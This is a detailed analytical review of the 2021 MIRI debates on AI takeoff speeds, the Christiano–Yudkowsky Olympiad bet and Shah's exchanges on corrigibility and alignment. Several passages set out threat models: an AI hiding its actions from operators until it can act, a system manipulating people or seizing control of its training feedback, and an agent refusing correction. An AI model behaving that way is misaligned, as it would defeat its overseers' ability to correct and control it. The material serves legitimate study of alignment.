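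Christiano also described the fastest takeoff he found plausible. In it, AI's output doubles once a year while people do the research. Once AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. These intervals add up to twelve months, so the whole explosion would be over within a year. Christiano thought this unlikely, because he expected AI to work alongside people and to have large physical effects first. He and Yudkowsky both expected an explosion eventually, but they disagreed about the years before it.

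### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds. He granted that a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one, but denied that the weaker one would have nearly as much effect.

He compared the gap to the difference between two nuclear reactors with multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. The multiplication factor is the ratio of each generation of neutrons to the one before. These two factors differ by only a fifth of a percent, but after ten thousand generations the first reactor has about one neutron left for every 22,000 it started with, while the second has about 22,000 times as many as at the start. He thought AI that improves AI would behave the same way, so a mediocre self-improver might come only a month or an hour before a great one. *MIRI Conversations technology forecasting and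 gradualism* calls this the "catastrophist" position, the view that something like a phase transition will happen near the human level.

Other thresholds were external to the AI. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to wait, but gains a reason to act once it can hide everything.

Yudkowsky also thought governments would keep weaker AI from having much effect on growth. It already took about a day to design a vaccine and far longer to get permission to sell it. A car that drove itself perfectly would still need approval, and AIs that built houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. Christiano and Cotra answered that the early growth would come from factories, chips, data centres and shipping, which face much less regulation than housing or medicine. Yudkowsky conceded that he would see a quadrupling of chip production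 with AI's help as part of an explosion.

This makes world output an awkward test of how suddenly AI will advance. If output never doubles over four years before the end, the reason could be that regulators held back growth, as Yudkowsky expected, even if he was wrong about how suddenly intelligence would improve.

Yudkowsky's best objection was to Christiano's assumption that investors will already be spending heavily on the line of research that leads to AGI. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not come from the centre of the transport industry, and that a field can absorb a trillion dollars while the important prototype is developed outside the areas that get most of the money. In November Christiano agreed that his argument depended on something like this assumption. He thought early aeroplanes supported his side, however, since they did very little until an industry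 had spent years improving them. In Cotra's paraphrase, he believed that AI's Wright brothers moment had already happened and, like the original, had not immediately been a big deal.

Christiano repeatedly asked for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had made the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected. He said that even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that already outspent every other on weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he expected AGI to be different, and that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would worry about it no more than about them.

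### Chimpanzees, elephants and dinosaurs

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump was again the human species. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but not 10% of their impact. Christiano had answered in his article that natural selection never optimised chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is optimising it. Engineers will be optimising AI for usefulness all along, he argued, so its usefulness should rise steadily.

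Yudkowsky thought this explained how AI might be different but gave no reason to expect that it would be. He saw the human case as evidence about which designs are possible, because a fairly small addition to an ape's brain produced a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

On 21 September, Cotra asked what would change if the difference between chimpanzees and humans were mostly brain size. Yudkowsky said it would change a lot, because intelligence would be less scary if more of the same brain predictably gave more of the same returns. He did not believe that size explained most of the difference, and pointed out that elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as ours and that bigger brains would have been a smaller relative burden for large dinosaurs. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses, and asked whether anyone had calculated how quickly evolution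 should have produced humans if size was what mattered. Yudkowsky had no such calculation to hand.

Christiano pointed out that brain size had been growing faster and faster among both primates and birds, and argued that whatever made humans special was therefore probably already at work in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said that better algorithms would produce the same pattern.

After about forty minutes, Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for an important innovation between dinosaurs and humans but not for one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model didn't require the second. Christiano asked whether that wasn't exactly what they were discussing. Yudkowsky said he hadn't thought so, then realised he had misread Cotra's original question and apologised.

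If the last step from ape to human was mostly growth, the human case still suggests that the benefits of intelligence rise steeply above some level, but it gives much less reason to think that a single new idea could carry an AI across that level.

In November, Yudkowsky tried another version, in which an investor who cared only about running speed would have backed cheetahs over early humans until very late in history, because building something faster than a cheetah takes a great deal of general intelligence. Christiano had trouble working out what the cheetahs stood for, and they spent several minutes settling it. Contrary to the analogy's assumption, he expected half-developed general AI to help the engineers already tinkering with robots.

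### Whether other trends say anything about AI

AI Impacts, a research group, had searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in measures as varied as bridge length and the power of explosives. Christiano said that hardly any of that history resembled what Yudkowsky expected from AI. Bensinger asked why the history should matter, since whether an algorithm that needs little compute can do science as well as a person is a fact about computer science and doesn't depend on how other technologies developed.

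Shulman gave the fullest answer. He argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, a single idea usually matters little, and that this has been true in computer science too. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that progress would accelerate wildly near the end, but said a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle". He was therefore close to Yudkowsky on how dramatic the ending would be, but closer to Christiano on how it would come about.

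Yudkowsky replied that this was like standing among early hominids and measuring how high animals can fly to judge whether one would leave the atmosphere. He thought Hanson had made the same mistake in 2008 when, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to unfold like the Industrial Revolution.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had figures for one disputed case, the board game Go. Yudkowsky counted DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a world champion in 2016, as a break in the trend. Christiano first guessed that its successor had been about five or six years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated in Elo points, the usual rating scale for such games. DeepMind rated the successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so this was sixteen years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware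 and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead and agreed this was a lot more than five. He still thought it was weak evidence about AGI, because hardly anyone had spent money on Go before.

Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo either. He recalled that superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had given it a 20% chance of beating the champion, and that he had not disagreed.

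They also argued over a forecast by Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book plotted the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky remembered the graph as excellent, but he also remembered Moravec using it to forecast, wrongly, human-level AI by about 2010. Christiano thought the forecast was for about 2030. They looked up the book during the conversation and found support for both dates. Moravec had expected enough computing power for a humanlike machine in a ten-million-dollar supercomputer before 2010, and in a thousand-dollar personal computer by 2030. Christiano still thought the book pointed to the later date, but conceded that it didn't give a very good reason for waiting until the computers were cheap.

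Moravec's 1988 forecast mattered because Cotra had made a similar one. Her "biological anchors" report uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimates when someone could afford that much. In his fictional dialogue of October, Yudkowsky argued that such methods are uninformative and cited Moravec's forecast as an example of extrapolation failing. Karnofsky replied in December. According to MIRI's summary, he argued that Moravec's predictions look good in hindsight, that Cotra's report gives a soft upper bound and not a date, and that it doesn't assume current methods will be enough.

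### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted bets because Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprised people who reasoned as Christiano did. If so, Christiano said, Yudkowsky should be able to name some future event that would surprise one of them more than the other. He offered to bet on test scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries, or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose.

Only one side could ever collect on most of the obvious bets. For example, Christiano would win if AI made the economy grow by 10% in a year, but Yudkowsky would win only if the world ended first, and then he could not collect. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano later gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, there would be four consecutive years of real growth above 10% that both men would attribute to automation.

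Other questions failed because Yudkowsky and Christiano would answer them the same way. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano also expected that step to take years, not the decades it had taken in chess. Cotra suggested betting on a basket of tests, with Yudkowsky winning if scores on enough of them rose faster than the size of the models would imply. Yudkowsky worried that he and Christiano would both look up the existing trend and make the same forecast. Because they gave nearly the same probabilities to results over the next few years, those results could do little to favour one view over the other.

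The two made more progress when Yudkowsky proposed working backwards from the end and asking which events would feel more like the other person's world. He said he would begin to feel he was in Christiano's world once someone had invested more than $50 billion in a single AI model, and much more so at $10 trillion. Christiano said he would worry if AI could fully replace programmers while total investment in it stayed small, or if a clever idea suddenly did more for a crowded field than spending four times as much on computing.

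The second of these seemed testable until they applied it to past advances. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, would have passed easily when it appeared in 2017. By Christiano's reading of the original paper, it improved English-to-German translation as much as about a hundredfold increase in computing would have, and English-to-French as much as about a tenfold increase. He said he didn't expect gains that large to continue. Yudkowsky did, and called this a promising point of difference, but they never agreed on the terms.

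On 3 November, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a new system that had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. One outside estimate was that DeepMind's earlier system, MuZero, would have needed four times as many frames to do as well. Yudkowsky wrote that, if true, this looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". Paul Christiano replied that few people had worked on the problem, that MuZero had never held the record for it, and that the two previous years had probably brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold. He said he might have given such a result a probability of around 10%. He argued that isolated results of that sort could not count for much unless Yudkowsky gave them more than 10% and accepted that his forecasts would be marked down whenever nothing dramatic happened.

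That is how evidence works for a view stated in probabilities, but it left Yudkowsky with little he could try to refute. He complained that whenever he named an event, Christiano replied that his own view was about future conditions, which were too unlike the present.

Christiano concluded that if they agreed about everything they could check, Yudkowsky had no better record and should stop claiming one. Yudkowsky thought each of them saw the present as matching his own theory's predictions, so each wanted the other to make the daring forecast. He also thought they had tried to settle terms before understanding where they disagreed. Christiano's conclusion seems right. AlphaGo and GPT-3 can't count as successes for a theory that predicts nothing unusual before the end, though the theory may still be true.

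### The Olympiad bet

On 21 September, Christiano offered, as one example among many, to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. In November, this became the only clear numerical disagreement he and Yudkowsky could find. The Olympiad sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

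Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would earn him more credit if he was right, but later settled on treating it as exactly 16%.

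The two numbers were for slightly different events, and Yudkowsky's was somewhat easier to satisfy than Christiano's. Yudkowsky first discussed the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest for AI systems, then noticed that its rules required the makers to release their system openly beforehand. He dropped that condition and stood by a chance above 16% that the ability would exist by the end of 2025, even if someone showed it only on old problems kept out of the training data.

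Christiano had raised his own estimate a good deal after looking up past contest papers. In some years a contestant can win gold by solving four of the six problems, and with four contests, AI would have four chances at an easy paper. He was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problems, and gave only a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3.

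Google DeepMind nearly won the bet for Yudkowsky in 2024, when its systems solved four problems and finished one point short of gold. For 2025, one bettor wrote on a related prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would concede or claim victory depending on whether there was a credible announcement that an AI built before 15 July had answered enough questions fully correctly. OpenAI made such an announcement on 19 July, according to a comment on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, and Google followed within days. Both companies' systems had solved the same five problems, just enough for gold.

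At first, a commenter on Christiano's post thought OpenAI's result did not yet meet the terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it already showed that the technical capability existed. The market later resolved yes and, according to another comment, Christiano confirmed the result.

The event given a 4% chance, an AI solving the hardest problem, did not happen. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind had solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest that year, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. No AI solved problem 3. Without that rule, people would have had to argue over whether the event had happened, because DeepMind's system took much longer than the contest allows.

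### How much the gold medals should change a reader's mind

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so the win counts two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by 67% to 33%, and one who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should now trust him twice as much. Christiano called this doubling "1 bit of epistemic credit". Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

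Even that rule gives too much weight to a hurried bet. One commenter said that 1.05 to one would be more sensible than two to one, because neither man had put much effort into his number. Christiano moved his statement about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote and accepted that readers might reasonably not update much. The bet tested their theories only indirectly, because it compared a few hours of thought by each man about a field in which Christiano said he had never worked.

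Few single bets could have given them much evidence. If 16% was the correct probability, this bet had a 16% chance of producing one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky and an 84% chance of producing about 0.13 bits against him. The average is about a twentieth of a bit in his favour, so he would have needed about twenty independent bets of this kind to expect the one bit he happened to get from this bet.

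Other people also did better than either of them. One commenter had given 30%, mostly on intuition. Another reported betting the prediction market down from 58% to 40%, which he thought a bargain. That 40% was 2.5 times the probability Yudkowsky had given to the actual result and five times Christiano's. A third commenter said that most people in deep learning would have gone above Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano admitted he was uneasy about being the one with the unusual opinion. The gold medals are therefore better evidence that Christiano was too pessimistic about machine mathematics than that Yudkowsky, who had given an 84% chance of no gold, had seen something others missed.

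Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change would move him towards Yudkowsky on the main question. But he listed several things the bet would not test, including whether trends continue and whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had been working on it.

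The path to gold doesn't look much like a jump either. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that general-purpose language models could already solve two of the six problems on the similar American olympiad, and that a specialised DeepMind system had solved four IMO problems the year before. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had done. Christiano had worried about an easy exam for the same reason. The medals came sooner than he expected, but treating them as a sudden leap adds a claim that was not part of the bet.

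### The other forecasts

The logs contain other forecasts that later events can settle, most of them Christiano's.

| Forecast in the logs | What happened |
|---|---|
| Christiano: Nvidia will lose ground to other AI-exposed companies, with the chip maker TSMC as the comparison, because it cannot keep its large markup | Nvidia rose far faster than TSMC and in October 2025 became the first company worth five trillion dollars |
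| Christiano: the value of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, will start below ten million dollars a year and then double annually | Coding tools grew much faster. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of a billion dollars a year |
| Christiano: a one-in-three chance that Tesla has full self-driving in 2024; if not, a 10% chance that Waymo covers about half of big US cities | Tesla's cars still needed a supervising driver at the end of 2024, and Waymo served only a few cities |
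| Christiano: by 2024, AI will translate in real time about as well as a good bilingual typist | Roughly right. OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation in May 2024 |

Christiano badly underestimated how much money AI would make, both for Nvidia and through coding tools. His forecast for coding tools, $10 million in 2022 and doubling every year, would have reached $80 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what one product was earning.

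Yudkowsky earns little credit from these results, because he made no competing forecasts. On Nvidia, he said he had no counterprediction, though he had remarked that such a large markup sounded "pretty un-Paul-ish". On Codex, he said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. His remark in the first log that AI companions could become a source of moral panic and a hundred-billion-dollar industry may also strike readers today, but he was listing things people might see in ten years if AGI had not arrived, and he gave no probability.

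Christiano's general predictions have proved more accurate than his numerical ones. He expected coding assistants to start out nearly useless, improve step by step, and greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. He also expected AI to take over AI research gradually. When he first described AI doing all of that research, Yudkowsky replied that it sounded like something that would come after the end of the world and so would not happen, though he didn't want to be definite before he knew what Christiano meant. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

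Spending also moved in the direction Christiano expected. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than 350 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI. Whether anyone has passed Yudkowsky's fifty-billion-dollar mark depends on which of his messages is used. On 21 September he wrote of spending on "particular AGI megaprojects", and a few days later he wrote of the amount invested in a model. OpenAI and its partners announced a megaproject called Stargate in January 2025, with a plan to spend 500 billion dollars on data centres over four years, but no single model has cost nearly fifty billion dollars to train. Yudkowsky had said that passing the mark would be only slight evidence for Christiano.

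The clearest case of either man naming an event in advance as evidence for his own view involves the Riemann hypothesis. In late September 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof before AI had much effect on economic growth would fit his view of AI progress better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing steadily at 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Yudkowsky said it wasn't, and put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years or so, and about 65% if it took longer.

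On those figures, an automated proof that came before such growth would favour Yudkowsky's view by between 1.2 to one and two to one. With the 90% that Christiano had guessed, the ratio would have been 2.7 to one. Christiano also wrote that this order of events would not surprise him much, because sustained 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof beforehand.

The test in "Takeoff Speeds" is unresolved because world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one. Neither man had predicted that it would by now.

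## Shah's exchange with Yudkowsky, and attempts to summarise the debates

On 6 November 2021, nine days before MIRI published the first log, Rohin Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of their September debate and asked them to check that he hadn't misrepresented them. Shah, who regularly summarised research papers for a newsletter, remarked that a conversation is much harder to summarise accurately than a paper. MIRI included the draft in Shah and Yudkowsky's log, with the speakers' corrections beneath the relevant passages. Shah published the final version on 23 January 2022 in issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, under the title *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"*.

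### The draft and its corrections

Shah reduced Yudkowsky's case to four steps.

1. People will keep improving AI until they have AGI. Then either someone careless destroys the world, or someone else uses AI to perform a pivotal act first.
2. Both outcomes take plans that change the whole world. The simplest way to produce such plans is to forecast what might happen, look for obstacles and search for ways around them. A long list of shallow rules of thumb probably won't be enough.
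3. Developers select AIs for impressive results, and so will eventually select for this general way of planning. They don't thereby select for any particular goal, and an AI with almost any goal has reason to survive and gain power.
4. None of the remedies people have suggested seems to prevent this.

This is close to what Yudkowsky had told Ngo over several sessions, although Shah left out the short window in which someone has to act. Shah then attributed five replies to Ngo. AI that isn't general might do alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world. A general AI might state plans without carrying them out. Developers might restrict how an AI reasons, or build one that aims for plans with certain properties, such as deference to its user. People might also agree not to use the riskiest systems.

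Yudkowsky and Ngo both answered within three hours. Three of their corrections changed the meaning of the summary.

| Shah's draft | Objection | Issue 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of the AI's plans | Yudkowsky: he doesn't think in those terms, and he hadn't ruled out every other kind of solution | Expect catastrophe "by default" |
| Narrow AI could plausibly do alignment research better than people, but probably won't get that far | Yudkowsky: this isn't plausible, because work that powerful makes an AI dangerous however it does the work | An AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already |
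| Ngo pins his hopes on "narrow AI" | Ngo: he means anything short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including general AIs that only answer questions | Ngo pins his hopes on AI "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency" |

In September, Yudkowsky had already made Ngo insert "by default." Two experts had therefore mistaken a claim about where events were heading for a claim that only one thing could change them.

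The correction about alignment research replaced one argument with another. In the draft, Yudkowsky forecasts how far a certain kind of AI will improve, and an experiment could prove him wrong. In the published version, the danger follows from alignment research itself. Shah's use of "plausible" was understandable, since Yudkowsky had called Ngo's idea one of the more plausible miracles anyone could specify in advance, but Shah had missed that Yudkowsky still considered it a miracle.

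Ngo also rejected a sentence that Shah had added to explain Ngo's view. Shah had written that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo thought plenty of people would use narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world, and Shah cut the sentence.

After the first correction, Shah asked whether he should also change the statement that selection does not constrain an AI's goals, since it used the same terms and seemed crucial to the argument. The log contains no answer, and the statement is still in issue 171.

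In at least one place, Shah's draft may have been closer to the September transcript than the corrected text is. Shah had written that an AI which only states plans might be a small improvement. Yudkowsky replied that it was no significant improvement if the plans were strong enough to save the world, and Shah removed the claim. But in September Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a closely related design, a planner that considers only hypothetical situations, would be noticeably less dangerous. Speakers who correct a summary give their view as they would put it when correcting it, which may differ from what they said in the original conversation.

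### The request about a "main argument"

Shah's draft introduced the four steps as Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase for anything he hadn't described that way himself. He had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions, and would have emphasised other things if asked other questions. He had made a similar request in the preface to his first log with Ngo, asking people not to write about "Eliezer's main scenario" but to say that he had sketched a hypothetical in a conversation in September 2021. He considered the first phrasing a guess about his state of mind, and often a wrong one, and the second a report of what the reader had seen.

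Shah accepted this but said it was still important to know what role the argument played in Yudkowsky's thinking. It might be one of several independent reasons for expecting doom, so that refuting it would barely affect his view. It might be his central reason, adapted for Ngo, and then refuting it would matter a great deal. Or it might be something he seldom thought about that happened to come up. Shah said that knowing would help him navigate the discussion, and would probably help his readers too. Yudkowsky didn't reply in the log, and issue 171 simply calls it his argument "in this dialogue".

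That wording is accurate, but a reader who finds a flaw in the second step can't tell from it whether Yudkowsky would care. An essayist usually shows how much a point matters by choosing what to include and how much space to give it, but in the chats those choices depended on Ngo's doubts.

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with a huge impact require consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is frightening, and that people will build AIs capable of it. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he thought that partial safeguards might hold until AI was strong enough for a pivotal act, that AI might acquire good enough goals without much effort, and that people would probably coordinate to avoid some of the worst risks. He wished that Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent longer discussing whether a fairly harmless AI could do useful alignment research.

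### Whether optimism depends on being vague

Yudkowsky took up that wish in a chat with Shah the same day. He said that people stay optimistic about AGI by describing their plans so abstractly that the details never have to fit together. In his example, someone proposes an AGI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, they briefly imagine it handing over recipes for protein factories that build nanomachines, and reply that it could save the world. When asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint, and reply that it is perfectly safe. If they had to describe megabytes of instructions for laying trillions of atoms in place, they would see both that the AGI was powerful and that nobody could check the instructions.

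He then asked Shah what it could look like, concretely, for a safely narrow AI to help with alignment research.

Shah didn't think the diagnosis applied to him, and said he found stories of doom vague too. They were specific about the pathogen or the nanomachines, but not about how anyone had built the superintelligence or why it had the wrong goals. He still gave three examples. An AI assistant could study the parts of a neural network and give each a name people would understand. It could go further and rewrite the network as readable Python code. Or it could search for inputs that make another AI misbehave, which people could use for training or testing.

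Yudkowsky replied that he had plenty of ideas like these. He said that about 5% of ideas work, so three might succeed if anyone could test sixty of his. But he argued that a clearer view of a network would only provide stronger evidence that it was planning to kill everyone, and nobody would know how to stop it. Shah pointed out that the search for bad inputs was meant to change the system as well as reveal its faults.

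Yudkowsky said that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean three things. An AI might hand over a textbook from the future, which he thought would be powerful enough but lethal. It might help with literature reviews, which would be safe but useless. Or it might help people interpret neural networks, which had always been the plan but which he didn't expect to be enough. Shah meant the last. He agreed that it was good to separate them, and found it revealing that this wasn't the crux of their disagreement.

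He seems to have been right. If Yudkowsky's diagnosis had been correct, Shah's optimism should have faded as he became more specific, and it didn't. Both men could picture the same tool but disagreed about how much of the problem would remain once people had it.

Shah asked for a concrete disaster in return, and Yudkowsky described a much larger version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. In his scenario, DeepMind trains it on video games, text, images, puzzles and tasks for robots. While DeepMind is arguing about whether to let it trade stocks, the system starts trying to manipulate people. When Shah asked what had caused that, Yudkowsky said the system would have worked out that some of its problems involved the things that generate text, namely people. It would plan around them as it had once planned around Goombas, the enemies in *Super Mario Bros*. DeepMind would recognise the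 warning but have no real fix, and meanwhile AGI would be getting easier for others to build. Shah could see how this led to catastrophe if nobody had solved alignment. Tallinn, who was following the exchange, later said this part had felt more tangible than the abstract discussion.

They came closer to their disagreement when Shah suggested training an AI on people's ratings of its replies to emails and tweets. Yudkowsky objected that people can only do this while the AI is too weak to harm or fool them, and that a pivotal act would be far outside anything in its training. He expected its planning ability to carry over but not its corrigibility. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He said Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, an analogy from the debate with Ngo.

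### A restatement that Soares accepted

Yudkowsky expected corrigibility to fail because he thought it conflicted with good planning, as he and Soares had tried to explain to Ngo. Shah thought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) might be a counterexample. In this design, an AI starts out uncertain about what people want and learns by watching them and asking questions.

Shah and Yudkowsky argued about CIRL for half an hour before Shah realised that he was using "corrigibility" in a different sense from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who had introduced the concept, meant whatever keeps an AI from wanting to kill its makers after they have built it wrong. A CIRL agent stops accepting corrections once it is confident that it knows best, which is fine only if its makers built it right. Shah had confused MIRI's sense of the word with Christiano's, although he knew that researchers at his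 former group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, habitually distinguished the two.

The next day he wrote out what he now understood. Soares said he wasn't yet confident that they had understood each other and offered some "checksums", short statements that Shah could compare with his own idea of corrigibility. One was that CIRL is not corrigible because the agent refuses corrections when it is "old and strong".

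Soares then suggested an ideological Turing test, in which someone tries to state an opponent's view well enough to pass for one of its supporters. He asked Shah what MIRI would still consider hard if people had settled on telling an AI to work out what they really want.

Shah answered that the main problem would be getting the AI to care about that target, because nobody can train an AI on it directly. Even if they could, the AI might learn some other goal that gave the same results in training but different ones later, such as when it was building nanomachines. He added that unreadable networks, competition, poor understanding of the issues and a shortage of time would make this harder. Soares called the answer "passable" but said it left out the likelihood that the first serious failure would kill everyone.

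Twenty minutes later, Shah said he was still most confused by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were. He could usually agree that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem, but he couldn't see why leaving one unsolved meant almost certain death. Yudkowsky replied that a rocket explodes unless its engineers constrain every part of it, and that most surprises are unpleasant when people work with powerful forces.

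Shah suggested that the crux might be whether people can learn anything about a superintelligence from experiments on AIs they can still control. Yudkowsky said that people do learn something from early failures. His example was the researchers at Dartmouth in the 1950s who hoped to make AI work in a single summer. They learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

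Shah could therefore state the argument to Soares's satisfaction without seeing how to get from "this could go wrong" to "this almost certainly will". He had read the September debate carefully and could question its participants, so an ordinary reader of the logs was unlikely to do better.

An approved summary can also hide a misreading. Shah's draft had Yudkowsky saying that "the plan itself" is risky, and Yudkowsky did not object to the phrase. On 7 November, Shah asked whether he or Yudkowsky, if much more intelligent, would really be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens free to correct it. Soares said he could but wouldn't want to, and Yudkowsky later gave much the same answer.

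Shah then realised he had misunderstood Yudkowsky as saying that any plan for building nanomachines is dangerous, whoever writes it. Yudkowsky had meant that reading a plan before following it gives people little safety, because a superintelligence with other goals would choose a plan that convinced them. The phrase fits either reading, and it appears unchanged in issue 171. Shah discovered the misunderstanding only because he drew a strange conclusion from the phrase and asked about it.

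### Debate between AIs

The two talked again on 13 November. Shah asked why people couldn't use one AI to help them supervise another, and Yudkowsky asked for a specific version. Shah chose debate, in which two copies of the same network each answer a question and then argue, and a human judge rewards the one with the better answer. Training would begin with mathematical proofs and questions of fact, move on to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and end with what to do next to carry out a pivotal act.

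Yudkowsky asked what the judges should do at that last stage, when the answer might be a DNA sequence to order by email and each AI calls the other's plan murderous. Shah replied that if the training had generalised perfectly, a large tree of arguments would justify the plan in terms people could understand. Yudkowsky said he flatly disbelieved the whole scheme. He complained that its supporters never made it concrete, though he admitted Shah had been more specific than he could get Christiano to be.

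Yudkowsky first objected that Shah's scheme wouldn't produce an AI capable enough to matter. He thought a model trained on text, and then on people's judgments of its text, might never learn to do original science, and that meanwhile a descendant of MuZero, which he named Living Zero, would end the world. Shah agreed that the simplest version of his scheme couldn't compete, but expected people to find a better one that still worked entirely in text.

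Yudkowsky also imagined people trying, and failing, to get interesting new designs from later GPT models by having them reason in writing. He underrated such models, which won Olympiad gold in 2025 by reasoning this way, though this doesn't settle whether they would be safe.

Shah then asked what would go wrong if the model learned to do science and the training generalised as its makers hoped. Yudkowsky asked what Shah thought would be inside such a model. He said that people doing science aim at a good prediction and invent tools such as calculus to reach it, and he doubted that a network could do the same work with nothing inside it pursuing a goal. He compared optimists to alchemists who want one material that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals itself like living tissue. Such alchemists can keep hoping as long as they know nothing about what gives a material these properties.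 Shah concluded that, from Yudkowsky's point of view, his question assumed the whole problem away, and Yudkowsky emphatically agreed.

They spent twenty more minutes working out whether they were discussing the model's predictions about the next piece of text or a scientist's predictions about the world.

In his last message, Shah accepted that a powerful AI would plan in the way Yudkowsky described and could cause a catastrophe. He wanted to know why it would be pursuing the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's answers often seemed circular to him, because they explained what an AI would do if it already had one. Shah listed four arguments that he understood without necessarily agreeing:

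- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good ones.
- The feedback people give an AI will contain errors, and even small errors are fatal.
- An AI with bad goals can behave well until it is strong enough to stop.
- Humans don't pursue the goal that evolution selected them for.

He asked whether these were Yudkowsky's reasons.

Yudkowsky had run out of energy, but when he later reread the log, he was unhappy that the series would end on a major unanswered question, so he wrote a reply. He said that training an AI on a goal produces a system whose own goals merely happened to agree with that goal during training, much as human goals once agreed with leaving descendants. He also argued that people can't show an AI what they really want, because they make systematic mistakes when rating things. An AI that learned to predict the ratings perfectly would also learn the mistakes, and would correctly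 conclude that it could raise its score by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the feedback.

Shah had already outlined both of these reasons, and he understood what Yudkowsky's arguments were. But in the comments on the log, he wrote that he had spent most of the conversation looking for whatever convinced Yudkowsky that doom was nearly certain and not just plausible, and that he hadn't found it. He put the chance of doom in his own debate scenario at perhaps 30%, and called that figure very unstable.

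### Scott Alexander's essays

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had a much larger and less specialised audience than Shah. On 18 January 2022, five days before issue 171 came out, his *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) retold the first debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

Alexander presented the discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky as a debate about two kinds of AI, using terms he associated with the researcher Eric Drexler. A tool AI does one thing very well, as a chess program does, and never considers anything else. An agent AI makes plans and pursues goals. In his telling, Ngo hopes tools can keep improving until one can perform a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky doubts it.

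Alexander's summary makes the debate much easier to follow, but Ngo and Yudkowsky had each objected to half of it in their emails to Shah. Ngo had said that he didn't mean narrow AI, and Yudkowsky had said that he would tell anyone who got stuck on the word "agent" to stop using it. Alexander couldn't have read these objections in the published series, because MIRI didn't release the emails until the end of February.

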